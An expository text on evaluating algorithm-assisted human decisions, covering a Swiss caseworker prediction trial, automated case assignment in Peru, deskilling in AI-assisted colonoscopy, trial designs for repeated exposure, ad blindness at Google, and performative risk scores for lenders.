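The employment service of the Swiss canton of Fribourg, a real counterpart to the hypothetical office in earlier sections, tested an algorithm that predicted how long each newly registered jobseeker would be unemployed, so that caseworkers could give early help to those at risk of long unemployment. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, analyse 3,183 jobseekers and 86 caseworkers from October 2013 to February 2014. After the first meeting, the caseworker answered questions about the jobseeker and estimated how long the person would be unemployed. The system then showed the algorithm's prediction for a random half of each caseworker's jobseekers.

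Showing caseworkers the predictions had little effect on average. Jobseekers whose predictions the caseworker saw were 0.9 percentage points more likely to have a second meeting within 30 days (standard error 1.1) and 1.5 percentage points more likely to find work within three months (standard error 1.3). The effects differed between groups, as shown here in percentage points.

| Predicted time out of work | Effect on having a second meeting within 30 days | Effect on finding work within 3 months |
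|---|---|---|
| Up to 90 days | +5.9 | +6.6 |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.1 | −0.8 |
| Over 180 days | −1.5 | −0.7 |

Caseworkers gave extra meetings to the people who seemed to need them least, while the people the algorithm was meant to help got nothing extra. Those who got the extra meetings found work sooner, and their pay after unemployment was no lower, so they didn't find work sooner by taking worse jobs. By 12 months, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

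The predictions were also poor, explaining less than 1% of the variation in how long people were out of work, compared with 3.3% for the caseworkers' own estimates. Giving more help to people predicted to be out of work for a long time would therefore have distributed it almost at random. The trial is still evidence of how caseworkers use predictions, but it can't show what accurate ones would have achieved.

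Arni and Körtner attribute the reaction to caseworkers' fear of blame. Supervisors in Switzerland track how long people stay unemployed and discuss it with their caseworkers. Without a prediction, a caseworker can blame a long spell of unemployment on a difficult client, but that excuse is weaker if the algorithm predicted a short spell.

In the paper's model, the caseworker wants each case to end within a benchmark that rises with the algorithm's prediction of how long the jobseeker will be unemployed. Suppose the benchmark equals the prediction, and a caseworker expects a jobseeker to be out of work for 100 days without extra help. If the prediction is 80 days, the caseworker has to shorten the spell by 20% to avoid blame. If it is 200 days, no extra effort is needed. If the prediction is 80 days but the caseworker expects 300, the spell would have to be 73% shorter, and the caseworker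 may not try. The model therefore implies that extra effort will go mainly to people whom both the algorithm and the caseworker expect to find work quickly. In the data, those people were about 13 percentage points more likely to get a second meeting if the caseworker saw the prediction.

Caseworkers in the control group didn't give more meetings to people they expected to find work quickly, so the simpler theory, that caseworkers like easy cases because they produce good results, doesn't explain the change. The prediction itself must have prompted it. The blame theory assumes that supervisors could see the predictions, but the experiment didn't vary this. Hiding the predictions from a random half of the supervisors would have directly tested the blame theory. It also doesn't explain why seeing the prediction made a second meeting 7 points less likely when both the prediction and the caseworker's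 estimate were in the middle range.

The main finding is also fairly fragile. Arni and Körtner looked at four kinds of caseworker behaviour, including sanctions and training courses, and found an effect only on meetings. The difference between short and medium predictions has a p-value of roughly 0.007, right around the Bonferroni threshold for eight tests (four behaviours, two comparisons each). Caseworkers also have limited hours, so extra meetings for people whose predictions they could see may have left fewer for the others on their list. The comparison would then exaggerate the effect of showing the predictions for everyone.

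Many caseworkers refused to fill in the extra questionnaire until their supervisors pressed them. Such reactions can cause a tool to fail before anyone measures its effects on clients, so they are worth measuring too. In *Creating a workforce of fatigued cynics?*, Döring, Mikkelsen and colleagues (2024) measured staff attitudes in a randomised trial at a Danish unemployment insurance fund. They found no evidence that introducing a decision tool made staff more cynical or tired of change, though they warn that the effects may have differed between newer and longer-serving employees.

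### Automated case lists in Peru

A rule can also affect decisions by choosing who makes them. Peru's environmental enforcement agency, OEFA, prosecutes firms that break environmental regulations. Its legal analysts establish the violations and propose fines, and a case generally expires if they don't finish within nine months of notifying the firm of the charges. Managers had always assigned the cases. In 2023 the agency built an algorithm that assigned cases to analysts based on each case's expected working time, complexity and expiry risk, and suggested a completion date for each step.

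Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, tested the lists and the dates separately, with 95 analysts and 1,405 cases. They randomised the lists by analyst. The algorithm first assigned every case. The researchers then erased the control group's lists and asked managers to divide those same cases among the control analysts, so the two groups worked on similar cases and differed only in how cases were matched to analysts. They randomised the dates by case. Control analysts saw dates on about a third of their cases, 22 of the analysts with automated lists saw them on half, and the other 34 saw them on all.

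By the end of 2023, analysts with managers' lists had finished 44% of their cases, and analysts with automated lists had finished 38%. After adjustment for differences between cases and analysts, automated lists reduced timely completion by 5.0 points (standard error 2.6), and suggested dates raised it by 4.4 points (standard error 2.4). Both effects are significant only at the 10% level. Without the adjustment, the loss from automated lists is 4.3 points (standard error 4.5), so the evidence for a loss depends a good deal on the control variables.

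The researchers attribute the loss to managers' knowledge of their staff, such as who wrote well or knew a given industry. The algorithm spread work evenly but had no data on these things. On managers' lists, a case was 15 percentage points more likely to be complex if the analyst was experienced, compared with only 3 points on the automated lists. The automated lists reduced timely completion by about 9.5 points for complex cases and made almost no difference for simple ones. The difference between these two effects is again significant only at the 10% level.

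Two features of the trial may have inflated the managers' results. The managers had to assign cases to only 39 analysts instead of 95, so they had more time to think about each one. The agency also cancelled some lists after the random draw, 7 of the 46 in the control group and 2 of the 58 in the other group. If the cancelled lists belonged to people who would have worked slowly, the managers' remaining analysts look better than they should. The two groups were similar in age, experience at the agency and case complexity, so a large distortion is less likely, but they could still have differed in speed.

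The gain from suggested dates may not mean that analysts finished more cases overall. Suppose an analyst has 20 cases, 10 of them with dates, and finishes 8 by the end of the year with or without the dates. If the dates had no effect, about 4 of the finished cases would have dates and 4 wouldn't. If the dates lead the analyst to finish one dated case in place of an undated one, the analyst finishes 5 dated cases and 3 undated ones. The completion rate is then 20 percentage points higher for dated cases, but the analyst still finishes 8 cases. On managers' lists, analysts with more dated cases did finish more cases overall, but managers chose who got those cases and may have given them to faster workers. The automated lists provide a cleaner test because analysts were randomly assigned to see dates on half or all of their cases. Those who saw more dates didn't clearly finish more cases.

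## Measuring how responses change with repeated exposure

People may respond to a rule differently on the hundredth day than on the first. They can learn to use it well, tire of its alerts, come to rely on it too much or lose a skill they no longer practise. A single before-and-after comparison of their behaviour cannot separate these changes from one another or from anything else that happened in the meantime.

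During a colonoscopy, doctors use a camera to search the bowel for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer, and some now have an AI system that marks suspected polyps on the screen. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system, and looked only at examinations done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous polyp, in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the centres introduced the system and in 22.4% in the three months after. They may have got out of the habit of searching carefully, but nobody assigned the system at random, and the patients may also have differed between the two periods.

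In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors who worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The seven less experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 31.9% of examinations in the first phase, 39.5% in the second and 36.3% in the third. A change in who did the examinations could account for most of the rise from the first phase to the third. The three doctors with the lowest detection rates in the first phase did the fewest examinations in the third, which would have raised the average to 35.8% even if all seven had kept their first-phase rates. The researchers' adjusted comparison also found no lasting gain or loss.

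That doesn't rule out a loss of skill. The less experienced doctors did their third-phase examinations about 17 months after their first-phase ones, and ordinary practice may have made up for any skill they lost by relying on the AI. To find out, the researchers would have needed a comparison group of similar doctors who worked the same months without the system.

### Four effects of exposure

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines four effects that separate these changes. In its setting, decision-makers such as doctors decide in each of several periods, with or without an algorithm's recommendation. Let $\bar{Y}_t$ be the average outcome in period $t$ if all the doctors had a given history. A history is written as a string of digits, one per period and ending with period $t$, where 1 means the doctors had the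 recommendation and 0 means they did not.

| Effect | Definition | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Global, $\tau_t$ | $\bar{Y}_t(1,\dots,1,1) - \bar{Y}_t(0,\dots,0,0)$ | What if doctors always have the tool instead of never? |
| Immediate, $\delta_t$ | $\bar{Y}_t(0,\dots,0,1) - \bar{Y}_t(0,\dots,0,0)$ | What if they get it for the first time now? |
| Habituation, $\Delta_t$ | $\bar{Y}_t(1,\dots,1,1) - \bar{Y}_t(0,\dots,0,1)$ | What does past use change while they have it? |
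| Skilling, $\lambda_t$ | $\bar{Y}_t(1,\dots,1,0) - \bar{Y}_t(0,\dots,0,0)$ | What does past use change once they lose it? |

Adding the immediate and habituation effects cancels the term $\bar{Y}_t(0,\dots,0,1)$ and leaves the global effect:

$$\tau_t = \delta_t + \Delta_t$$

Suppose a hospital tests a diagnostic tool for five months. The table gives invented figures for how often doctors with each history of exposure to the tool would make the right diagnosis in month 5.

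| Doctors' history | Right diagnoses in month 5 |
|---|---|
| Never had the tool | 70% |
| Got it for the first time in month 5 | 82% |
| Had it in all five months | 71% |
| Had it for four months and lost it in month 5 | 63% |

The immediate effect is +12 percentage points, the habituation effect is −11 and the global effect is +1. A trial that only compared doctors who always had the tool with doctors who never did would show almost no effect, and the hospital might scrap a tool that helps new users a lot. Wang and Baiocchi suggest regular refresher training in such a case, or offering the tool only for the decisions where it helps most. If the tool harmed new users and helped experienced ones, the hospital could make doctors practise with it before using it on patients.

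The signs of the effects don't show why the benefit faded. The doctors may have begun to accept every recommendation or to ignore them all. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing them to find out which. The hospital's records could also help, because the software can log its recommendation even when it doesn't show it. Doctors who rely on the tool too much will follow more of its wrong recommendations, while doctors who are tired of it will follow fewer of its right ones. In this example, the skilling effect is −7, which suggests over-reliance, since doctors who had merely ignored the tool would have no obvious reason to do worse without it.

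The definitions also separate the effect of exposure from the effect of the calendar. In month 1 nobody has any past exposure, so the global and immediate effects are the same. Suppose both were +8. The global effect then fell by 7 points by month 5, which breaks down as

$$\tau_5 - \tau_1 = (\delta_5 - \delta_1) + \Delta_5 = (12 - 8) - 11 = -7$$

The tool became 4 points more useful to a new user, perhaps because cases were harder in winter, while four months of earlier use reduced its usefulness by 11 points.

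Alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore a system that gives too many warnings, could depend on how many alerts people currently get or on how long they have been getting them. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. With each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder. But acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months, so these clinicians seem to have responded to the current number of alerts rather than to past exposure. Another study cited by Ancker and colleagues did find a decline, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Both results are observational. In an experiment, doctors who have just received the tool get as many alerts as doctors who have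 had it for months, so a difference between them must come from past exposure.

### Staggered starts and stops

A hospital can assign exposure histories at random, although it cannot observe the same doctor with all four. Wang and Baiocchi propose a stepped double wedge design. An ordinary stepped wedge trial introduces a treatment to different groups at different times, and the double version also withdraws it from some groups at different times.

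In *Minimax designs for causal effects in temporal experiments with treatment habituation* (2019), Basse, Ding and Toulis had already worked out how to divide people among staggered start times. One of their motivating examples was an American programme that mailed households monthly reports on their energy use. Households cut their consumption after the first report, but the effect shrank sharply after a few more. Wang and Baiocchi add staggered stop times, which they need to measure the skilling effect.

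Their formula gives the group sizes that minimise the worst-case total squared error of all the estimates. For 200 doctors over five months, it produces these groups after rounding.

| Group | When the doctors have the tool | Number of doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Always on | Months 1 to 5 | 25 |
| Always off | Never | 30 |
| Staggered start in month 2, 3, 4 or 5 | From that month onwards | 19, 20, 21 and 24 |
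| Staggered stop in month 2, 3, 4 or 5 | Until the month before | 14, 14, 15 and 18 |

In month 5, the researcher estimates the global effect by comparing the 25 doctors who have always had the tool with the 30 who never have. Comparing the 24 who have just received it with the 30 who never had it gives the immediate effect, and comparing the 25 who have always had it with the 24 who have just received it gives the habituation effect. Comparing the 18 who have just lost the tool with the 30 who never had it gives the skilling effect. Each comparison is within one month, so seasons and changes in the mix of patients affect both groups.

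The groups are larger in earlier months. In month 2, doctors who will start with the tool in month 3, 4 or 5 still count as "never", and those who will stop later still count as "always".

The double wedge estimates the global effect less precisely than a simple trial that gives the tool to 100 doctors throughout and withholds it from the other 100. In month 5, the double wedge's estimate uses only 55 of the 200 doctors, while the simple trial's would use all of them. If doctors' monthly accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error in month 5 is 2.7 points with the double wedge and 1.4 with the simple trial. In the invented example, the double wedge would easily detect the immediate effect of +12 and the habituation effect of −11, but neither design could distinguish the global effect of +1 from zero. A longer double-wedge trial needs more groups, so the same doctors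 would be split into smaller ones.

Staggering when exposure stops doesn't suit a published formula, because borrowers will remember it. A lender can stagger the months in which borrowers learn the formula, which separates the immediate effect from habituation. But it can measure the skilling effect only for something it can withdraw, such as the reward for texts, and even then it would have to tell borrowers that the reward had ended.

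### Why randomising each decision gives a biased answer

Many trials randomize each decision separately, as the Wisconsin trial effectively did, so decision-makers get only partly used to the tool. Raji and Liu model how this affects judges' reliance on a score, and Wang and Baiocchi calculate its effect on the quality of decisions.

In their model, each decision has two options, one of them correct, and the tool recommends the correct one with probability $\mu$. If $\mu$ is 0.9, a recommendation that changes a doctor's choice from disagreeing to agreeing with the tool corrects a mistake in 90% of cases and causes one in 10%. A rise of 10 percentage points in agreement therefore adds 8 points to the share of correct decisions.

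Suppose seeing a recommendation raises agreement by 10 points at first, and constant exposure eventually changes agreement further in one of three ways.

- With automation bias, the doctor increasingly follows the tool whether it is right or wrong, and agreement rises by another 20 points.
- With alert fatigue, the doctor loses trust after seeing mistakes. Agreement falls by 20 points times the share of cases in which the doctor has seen the tool make a mistake, which is 2 points if the doctor always has the tool.
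- With gradual calibration, the doctor learns when to trust the tool, and agreement rises by 20 points when it is right and falls by 20 when it is wrong.

A trial that shows the recommendation in a random half of cases produces only half of each change that comes with repeated exposure. The table compares the estimate from a long trial of this kind with the true effect of always having the tool, in percentage points of correct decisions.

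| Change with exposure | True effect | Estimate when each decision is randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | 24 | 16 |
| Alert fatigue | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| Gradual calibration | 28 | 18 |

For automation bias, the error in a long trial is

$$-(1-p)(2\mu-1)\beta_S$$

Here $p$ is the share of decisions with a recommendation and $\beta_S$ is the change in agreement from full exposure. In the example, the expression equals −0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2, or −8 points. Including more doctors doesn't reduce its size. Showing recommendations in 90% of cases would reduce its size to 1.6 points, but would leave few unassisted decisions for comparison.

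These calculations assume no carry-over, meaning that past use of the tool doesn't affect unassisted decisions. Suppose instead that doctors become 7 points worse at working alone if they use the tool in every case, and 3.5 points worse if they use it in half of their cases. In a trial that gives them the tool in half of their cases, their unassisted decisions are then 3.5 points worse than those of doctors who never had it, so the tool looks 3.5 points better than it is.

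Randomising each decision still has an advantage, because it compares decisions made by the same doctor, so differences in skill between doctors matter less. Wang and Baiocchi simulated this design and the double wedge and compared their typical errors in estimating the global effect, counting both bias and chance. With automation bias as strong as in the table, the double wedge had smaller errors only in trials with more than about 175 decision-makers. That threshold rose to about 833 when the change in agreement was 10 points instead of 20, and to about 3,678 when it was 5 points. With alert fatigue, the threshold was more than 5,800 even in the strongest case.

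Few trials are that large. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed randomised trials of algorithmic assistance published between January 2023 and June 2026, and the median trial had 89 decision-makers. A researcher who only wants the global effect would therefore often do better to give half of the doctors the tool throughout and the rest no tool. This design avoids the bias and is more precise than the double wedge. The double wedge is worth using when the hospital needs to know whether a benefit is fading or a skill is disappearing.

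Only 51 of the 274 trials in the review (18.6%) took steps to measure how the effect changed with exposure or whether it persisted after people lost the tool, although every trial included people who used the tool more than once. Three quarters of the trials took place in a laboratory or used written cases, and the median participant made 28 decisions, which may be too few for habits to form. The figure of 51 is approximate because an AI research tool found and screened the papers and extracted their details, which one researcher then checked. She changed its answer on repeated exposure for 36 trials, 22 of them from "no" to "yes".

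### How Google measured ad blindness

Online companies faced the same problem earlier, with users instead of doctors. People who see many poor advertisements learn to ignore them. Google's researchers call this ads blindness, and they call the opposite, a growing willingness to click, ads sightedness. In a short experiment, putting more advertisements on the page will increase clicks because users haven't yet learned to ignore them.

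Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain why running the experiment for longer didn't let Google measure how users' responses change with repeated exposure. The direct effect of showing more ads changes with the season and with updates to the system, and even small changes can be larger than the slow effect of learning. The researchers tried to adjust for these changes statistically and found it basically impossible.

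Researchers can measure what users learn from repeated exposure by adding a post-period to the experiment. For several months, one group of users sees the old version of a page and another sees the new one. Both groups then see the same version, so any remaining difference in how often they click must come from what they learned earlier. Wang and Baiocchi call this difference a skilling effect if both groups go back to the old page, and a habituation effect if both get the new one.

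A post-period gives no results until the treatment has ended, which may take months. The researchers therefore also designed the cookie-cookie-day experiment, named after the small files that identify a browser. One group of browsers gets the new page every day. A second group also gets it, but the researchers draw this group afresh each day from a large pool that almost always gets the old page, so only users in the first group are used to the new one. The difference between the two groups' responses is the habituation effect, which the researchers can follow as it develops.

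They tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements and found that users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, at a similar speed for each change. An invented example shows what this means for a short test. Suppose a page with more advertisements would get 15% more clicks if users behaved as before, but users eventually become 15% less likely to click, and half of this change happens in the first 30 days. After $t$ days, the number of clicks relative to the old page is

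$$1.15 \times \left[1 - 0.15\left(1 - 2^{-t/30}\right)\right]$$

On day 14, the new page gets 10% more clicks than the old one. By day 90 the gain has disappeared, and eventually the new page gets 2% fewer clicks, so a company that decided after two weeks would choose the wrong page.

The accompanying paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015), reports that the quality of the ads users had seen or clicked on drove both blindness and sightedness. In response, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which the researchers say had a positive effect on the business.

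Another objection was that people who keep their cookies for months are unusual. The researchers replied that this could hardly explain why ad quality predicted users' reactions so well. That is a good argument against a purely technical error, but it doesn't rule out that bad ads drove some users away. The model linking ad quality to learning also rested on few observations, because each one took about three months. It didn't cover changes to page design, whose effects the researchers found much harder to predict.

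The daily draws need a large pool of users and changes to the experimentation system. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, describe a simpler method that Microsoft uses on ordinary experiments. It measures how much the gap between treatment and control changes from the start of the experiment to late in it, and attributes that change to learning. In the hospital example, this method would give −7 points instead of the true habituation effect of −11, because the tool's effect on new users changed over the same months. The method is accurate only if the immediate effect stays constant. Sadeghi and colleagues acknowledge that seasonal changes can distort the estimate, but consider large distortions rare.

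Comparing results day by day can be enough to catch a misleading one. On Microsoft's news page, msn.com, a button for the Mail app replaced the Outlook.com button, and clicks on it rose by 28%, but the increase shrank rapidly each day. The researchers believe that users who wanted Outlook.com kept clicking in confusion until they learned that the button had changed. Microsoft stopped the experiment early.

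### People who leave and rules that change

Repeated exposure can also change which users stay. Suppose an experiment on a website has 1,000 users in each group. Half of them click on four advertisements a month and half click on two, an average of three. The treatment group sees a new page that drives away 200 of the light clickers and changes nothing else. The remaining 800 users click 2,600 times a month, so the average rises to 3.25 although the total has fallen from 3,000. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) warns that averages over active users may miss a treatment's cumulative effect for this reason.

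For clicks or spending, the researcher can keep everyone in the comparison and record zero for those who leave, as Sadeghi and colleagues suggest. This doesn't work for diagnoses, because leaving the trial doesn't mean a doctor made no correct diagnoses. If the doctors who dislike a tool are the ones who leave, the habituation effect will look better than it is. A hospital can at least compare how many doctors leave each group.

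Wang and Baiocchi also assume that the algorithm stays the same throughout the trial. If the hospital updates the tool in month 3, doctors who have always had it and those who first get it in month 5 both use the new version that month, so comparing them remains fair. But the first group formed its habits partly on the old version, and no future doctor will have that history. Tools based on large language models add to this problem because their output depends on what each user types and can adapt to that user.

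The double wedge also requires that doctors don't act on what they expect to happen later. A doctor who knows that the tool will disappear next month may start practising without it. Keeping the schedule secret reduces this problem, but the hospital may then have to take a tool away without notice. Doctors in different groups may also talk to each other or compete for the same intensive care beds. Wang and Baiocchi suggest randomising whole hospitals in such cases, which would need many more doctors.

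A trial can also end before people have finished adapting. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Experiments on these platforms typically last three days to three months. The participants agreed that short-term and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs. In 95% of 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months.

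That is reassuring for small changes to a product, but effects can keep changing after two months. At the music service Pandora, changing the number of advertisements could have more than twice the effect after a year that it had after two months. Facebook removed several quality rules, including one against clickbait, from its ranking formula for a random group of users. These users were more active than others by most measures after one month, but less active after two years.

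The Netflix figure is also weak evidence about lenders or welfare offices. Netflix viewers have little to gain from working out how the service ranks films, but borrowers have a reason to keep experimenting and to tell each other what works. The fraudster who worked out a lender's formula with 30 SIM cards spent months on it, so a two-month trial might have ended before anyone discovered how to do it.

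## Using successive experiments to choose a better rule

After measuring how people respond to a rule, its designer still has to decide what the rule should achieve. A lender that knows how its scores affect defaults can look for the score that proves accurate, the one that leads to the fewest defaults or the one that earns the most money, and these can be very different.

In this invented example, a lender gives all first-time borrowers the same published risk score $\theta$, a number from 0 to 1 meant to be their probability of default. A higher score brings a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The true default rate is $0.10 + 0.4\theta$, but the lender doesn't know this formula.

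At a score of 0.10, 14% of borrowers default. Retraining raises the score to 0.14, after which 15.6% default, and further retraining gives scores of 0.156, 0.162 and 0.165. The scores approach 0.167, the performatively stable score, at which 16.7% of borrowers default and the lender has no reason to change anything. Getting within 0.001 of it takes five rounds of retraining, and in each round the lender has to wait for the loans to fall due.

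A lender can find the stable score with one round of experimentation. Suppose it randomly gives 5,000 borrowers a score of 0.10 and another 5,000 a score of 0.20, and 14% of the first group and 18% of the second default. The slope is then 0.04 / 0.10 = 0.4, and the default rate at a score of zero is 0.10. The stable score solves $\theta = 0.10 + 0.4\theta$, which gives 0.10 / 0.6, or 0.167. The standard error is about 0.07 for the slope but only about 0.007 for the stable score, because the stable score lies between the two scores the lender tried.

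### Stable and optimal scores

The performatively optimal score is the one with the lowest loss after people have responded. If $p$ is the default rate at a score of $\theta$, the expected squared loss is

$$p(1-p) + (p-\theta)^2$$

The first term measures how hard it is to predict which borrowers will default, and the second measures how far the score is from the average default rate. At the stable score the second term is zero, but the first is 0.139. At a score of zero the terms are 0.09 and 0.01, so the loss is only 0.100, the lowest of any score. This optimal score is wrong as a prediction, since 10% of borrowers still default. The lender reduces its loss by charging low interest, which makes defaults rarer and therefore easier to predict.

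For a riskier group whose default rate is $0.50 + 0.4\theta$, the stable score is 0.833, with a loss of 0.139, and the optimal score is 1, with a loss of 0.100. The lender minimises its squared loss by publishing a prediction of certain default and charging so much interest that 90% of borrowers default. If the score is off by the same amount, squared loss is the same for a group in which 10% default as for one in which 90% do.

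The lender may also care more about money than accuracy. Suppose it charges the first group interest of 25 + 100θ on a loan of 100 and loses the whole 100 when a borrower defaults. The table compares three scores for that group.

| Score | What it achieves | Default rate | Squared loss | Profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lowest squared loss, fewest defaults | 10% | 0.100 | 12.50 |
| 0.167 | Matches the default rate it produces | 16.7% | 0.139 | 18.06 |
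| 0.5 | Highest profit | 30% | 0.250 | 22.50 |

No experiment can determine which of these rows is best. Squared loss is a sensible objective for a weather forecaster, who can't change the weather, but a lender whose score changes the default rate has to say what it wants to happen to its borrowers and then measure that outcome in each arm of the experiment. One clear advantage of the stable score is that the lender can publish it without misleading anyone.

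Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. With one choice of settings, the stable rule predicts a 75% chance of heads, and heads comes up 75% of the time. The optimal rule predicts 83%, and although heads then comes up only 77% of the time, the loss is lower. They also prove that stable and optimal rules are close when people respond weakly and the loss function has a pronounced minimum. For the lender above, the theorem guarantees only that the two scores differ by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

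### Small perturbations

A lender can improve a score without knowing how people respond to every possible score. It only needs the gradient, which is how fast the loss changes as the score changes. If it randomly gives each borrower a score of 0.05 or 0.15, the losses will be about 0.1105 and 0.1345. Dividing the difference in losses by the 0.10 difference in scores gives a gradient of 0.24 at the midpoint, so the lender should lower its score from 0.10.

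Retraining would raise the score above 0.10 because a higher score fits the data better when the default rate is fixed at 14%. This part of the gradient is −0.08. But a higher score also causes more defaults, which adds 0.32 to the gradient, and retraining leaves out this second part.

A smaller perturbation disturbs borrowers less but makes the estimated gradient less precise. With 5,000 borrowers in each arm, the gradient of 0.24 has a standard error of about 0.055. With scores of 0.095 and 0.105, the standard error would be ten times larger, and the lender would need a hundred times as many borrowers to restore the original precision. A large perturbation, though, may miss a bend in the curve. A rule with 20 weights has 20 gradients, so the lender has to perturb each weight in turn or vary them all at random.

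Viviano and Rudder (2020) use the same idea in *Policy design in experiments with unknown interference* (since revised) to choose what share of a population to treat when treated people affect others. They pair similar regions, treat a slightly larger share of people in one than in the other, and divide the difference in average outcomes by the difference in shares.

They tested this in Pakistan in 2022 with Precision Development, a charity that phones farmers with recorded local weather forecasts. The main experiment covered 25 counties with about 287,000 farmers. In the first wave, the charity called 40% of farmers in 12 counties and 60% in the other 13. In the second wave, it called 60% and 80%. Interviewers asked a sample of farmers to predict the next day's temperature, and the researchers measured how far the answers were from the charity's forecast.

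Calling more farmers reduced this gap when about 50% were getting calls (p = 0.02). Most of the gain came from farmers who got no calls, probably because others told them the forecast. In a survey, 80% of farmers said they shared weather information. When about 70% were getting calls, the estimated gain from calling more was less than a tenth as large and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). Viviano and Rudder conclude that 70% is close to the best share, and that stopping there would save about $1 million a year if the charity served all of Pakistan's farmers.

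The evidence that 50% is too low is stronger than the evidence that 70% is enough. The second estimate comes from 583 answers, and the researchers warn that a small sample can easily miss a real gain. The two waves also took place in different seasons. The researchers had no measurements from before the calls began, so they had to assume that the counties would otherwise have had similar results.

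The charity had fixed both shares in advance, so the results of the first wave didn't determine the second. The experiment therefore tested whether researchers can measure a gradient in the field, but not what happens when they follow one for several waves. Viviano and Rudder have a design for that, in which each pair of regions gets its next policy from the gradient measured in a different pair. Otherwise, a region's chance results could influence its own next policy. They prove that the shortfall from the best policy shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of regions. The proof assumes that all regions respond alike, that returns diminish, and that one wave doesn't affect the next. The last assumption fails for a published credit formula if the same borrowers take part in every wave.

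Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has deployed a series of real models and recorded the data each produced. They point out that such a study would be expensive, possibly unethical, and informative only about the models the researchers tried.

### Fitting a response model

The straight line through the lender's two arms is a simple response model that the lender can use to predict the loss at scores nobody has tried. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a general version of this approach by Lin and Zrnic. The rule-setter tries a range of rules, fits a model of how the data change with the rule, and finds the best rule according to the model. The model can be wrong because it was fitted to too few observations or has the wrong shape.

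Assuming the wrong relationship between score and default rate is the bigger danger, since more data from the same two arms won't fix it. Suppose the default rate is 14% at a score of 0.10 and 18% at 0.20, but stays at 14% for every score below 0.10 because lower interest no longer helps anyone. The two arms give the same results as before, so the lender again chooses a score of zero. But the loss there is now 0.140, slightly worse than at the stable score. A third arm at 0.02 would have revealed the problem. The stable score is still right and lies between the two arms, while the score of zero was an extrapolation beyond them.

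Extrapolating upwards is just as risky. If the lender underestimated the slope by one standard error, it would put the most profitable score at about 0.72 instead of 0.5. If it overestimated the slope by the same amount, it would put that score at about 0.34.

The lender can also measure too early. Suppose borrowers get used to a score of 0.10 before the experiment, and only half of them adjust to a new score within a month. After a month, the default rate in the 0.20 arm is 16% instead of 18%. The lender then estimates a slope of 0.2 and puts the stable score at 0.15. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe models of gradual adjustment like this one, but a lender using them would have to follow each arm for several months to see how fast borrowers adjust.

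The Kenyan phone experiment is the best field test of this approach, though it went from measured costs to a tested rule only once. Its model needed a separate cost for every habit. Chen, Chen and Li (2024), in *Practical Performative Policy Learning with Strategic Agents*, try to avoid specifying costs. They assume that people choose among a few options and consider only how the rule would treat each one. A college applicant, for instance, might be able to reach one of five bands on a language test. Even if the college's model has thousands of weights, the applicant needs to know only the probability of admission for each band. Chen and colleagues train a classifier to predict the chosen band from those five probabilities, then adjust the admission policy to suit the predicted choices. Every applicant provides a data point, whereas a method that keeps only the average result of each policy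 gets one data point per policy.

However, applicants who face different probabilities also differ in background. Unless the college varies its policy at random, a classifier that uses only the probabilities may count an effect of background as a response to the rule. Chen and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and on real records with simulated responses, so nobody knows how well it predicts the responses of actual applicants.

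### Bandit methods and the cost of exploration

Trying out rules means using some bad ones. Bandit methods, named after slot machines, are designed to limit the resulting losses by moving towards the rules that seem best while still testing others. Researchers measure these losses as regret, the extra loss compared with always using the best rule.

Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a bandit method by Jagadeesan and colleagues that uses data from one rule to eliminate others. Suppose the lender has tried only a score of 0.10, which led to a default rate of 14% and a loss of 0.122, and is confident that the default rate changes by at most 0.5 points for each point of score. At a score of 0.9, at most 54% of borrowers would default, so the loss would be at least 0.378, and the lender has no reason to try it. The same calculation excludes every score above 0.34, so one deployment has eliminated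 about two thirds of the range.

The method depends on the limit of 0.5, which the lender can't learn from old records. If the limit is too low, the lender may exclude the best score without trying it, and if it is very high, the lender can exclude almost nothing. A rule with many weights also leaves far more combinations to eliminate. Chen and colleagues criticise bandit methods for needing too many deployments and for getting a single number from each one. The second criticism doesn't fully apply here, because the lender uses all the data to judge other scores.

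Regret also depends on the objective. In the lender's two-armed experiment, the 5,000 borrowers with a score of 0.20 have about 200 more defaults than they would have had with 0.10. An experiment with arms at 0 and 0.10 would measure the slope slightly better, with a standard error of 0.065, and prevent about 200 defaults instead of causing them, but the lender would earn 3.60 less on each loan in the lower arm. A bandit method set up to maximise profit would send more and more borrowers towards a score of 0.5, at which 30% default, and would count their defaults only to the extent that they lost the lender money.

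Bandit methods also need quick results. An online shop learns within minutes whether a customer clicked and can soon stop using a bad page. A lender may have to wait months to see who defaults, and by then it may have used the worse scoring rule on thousands of people.

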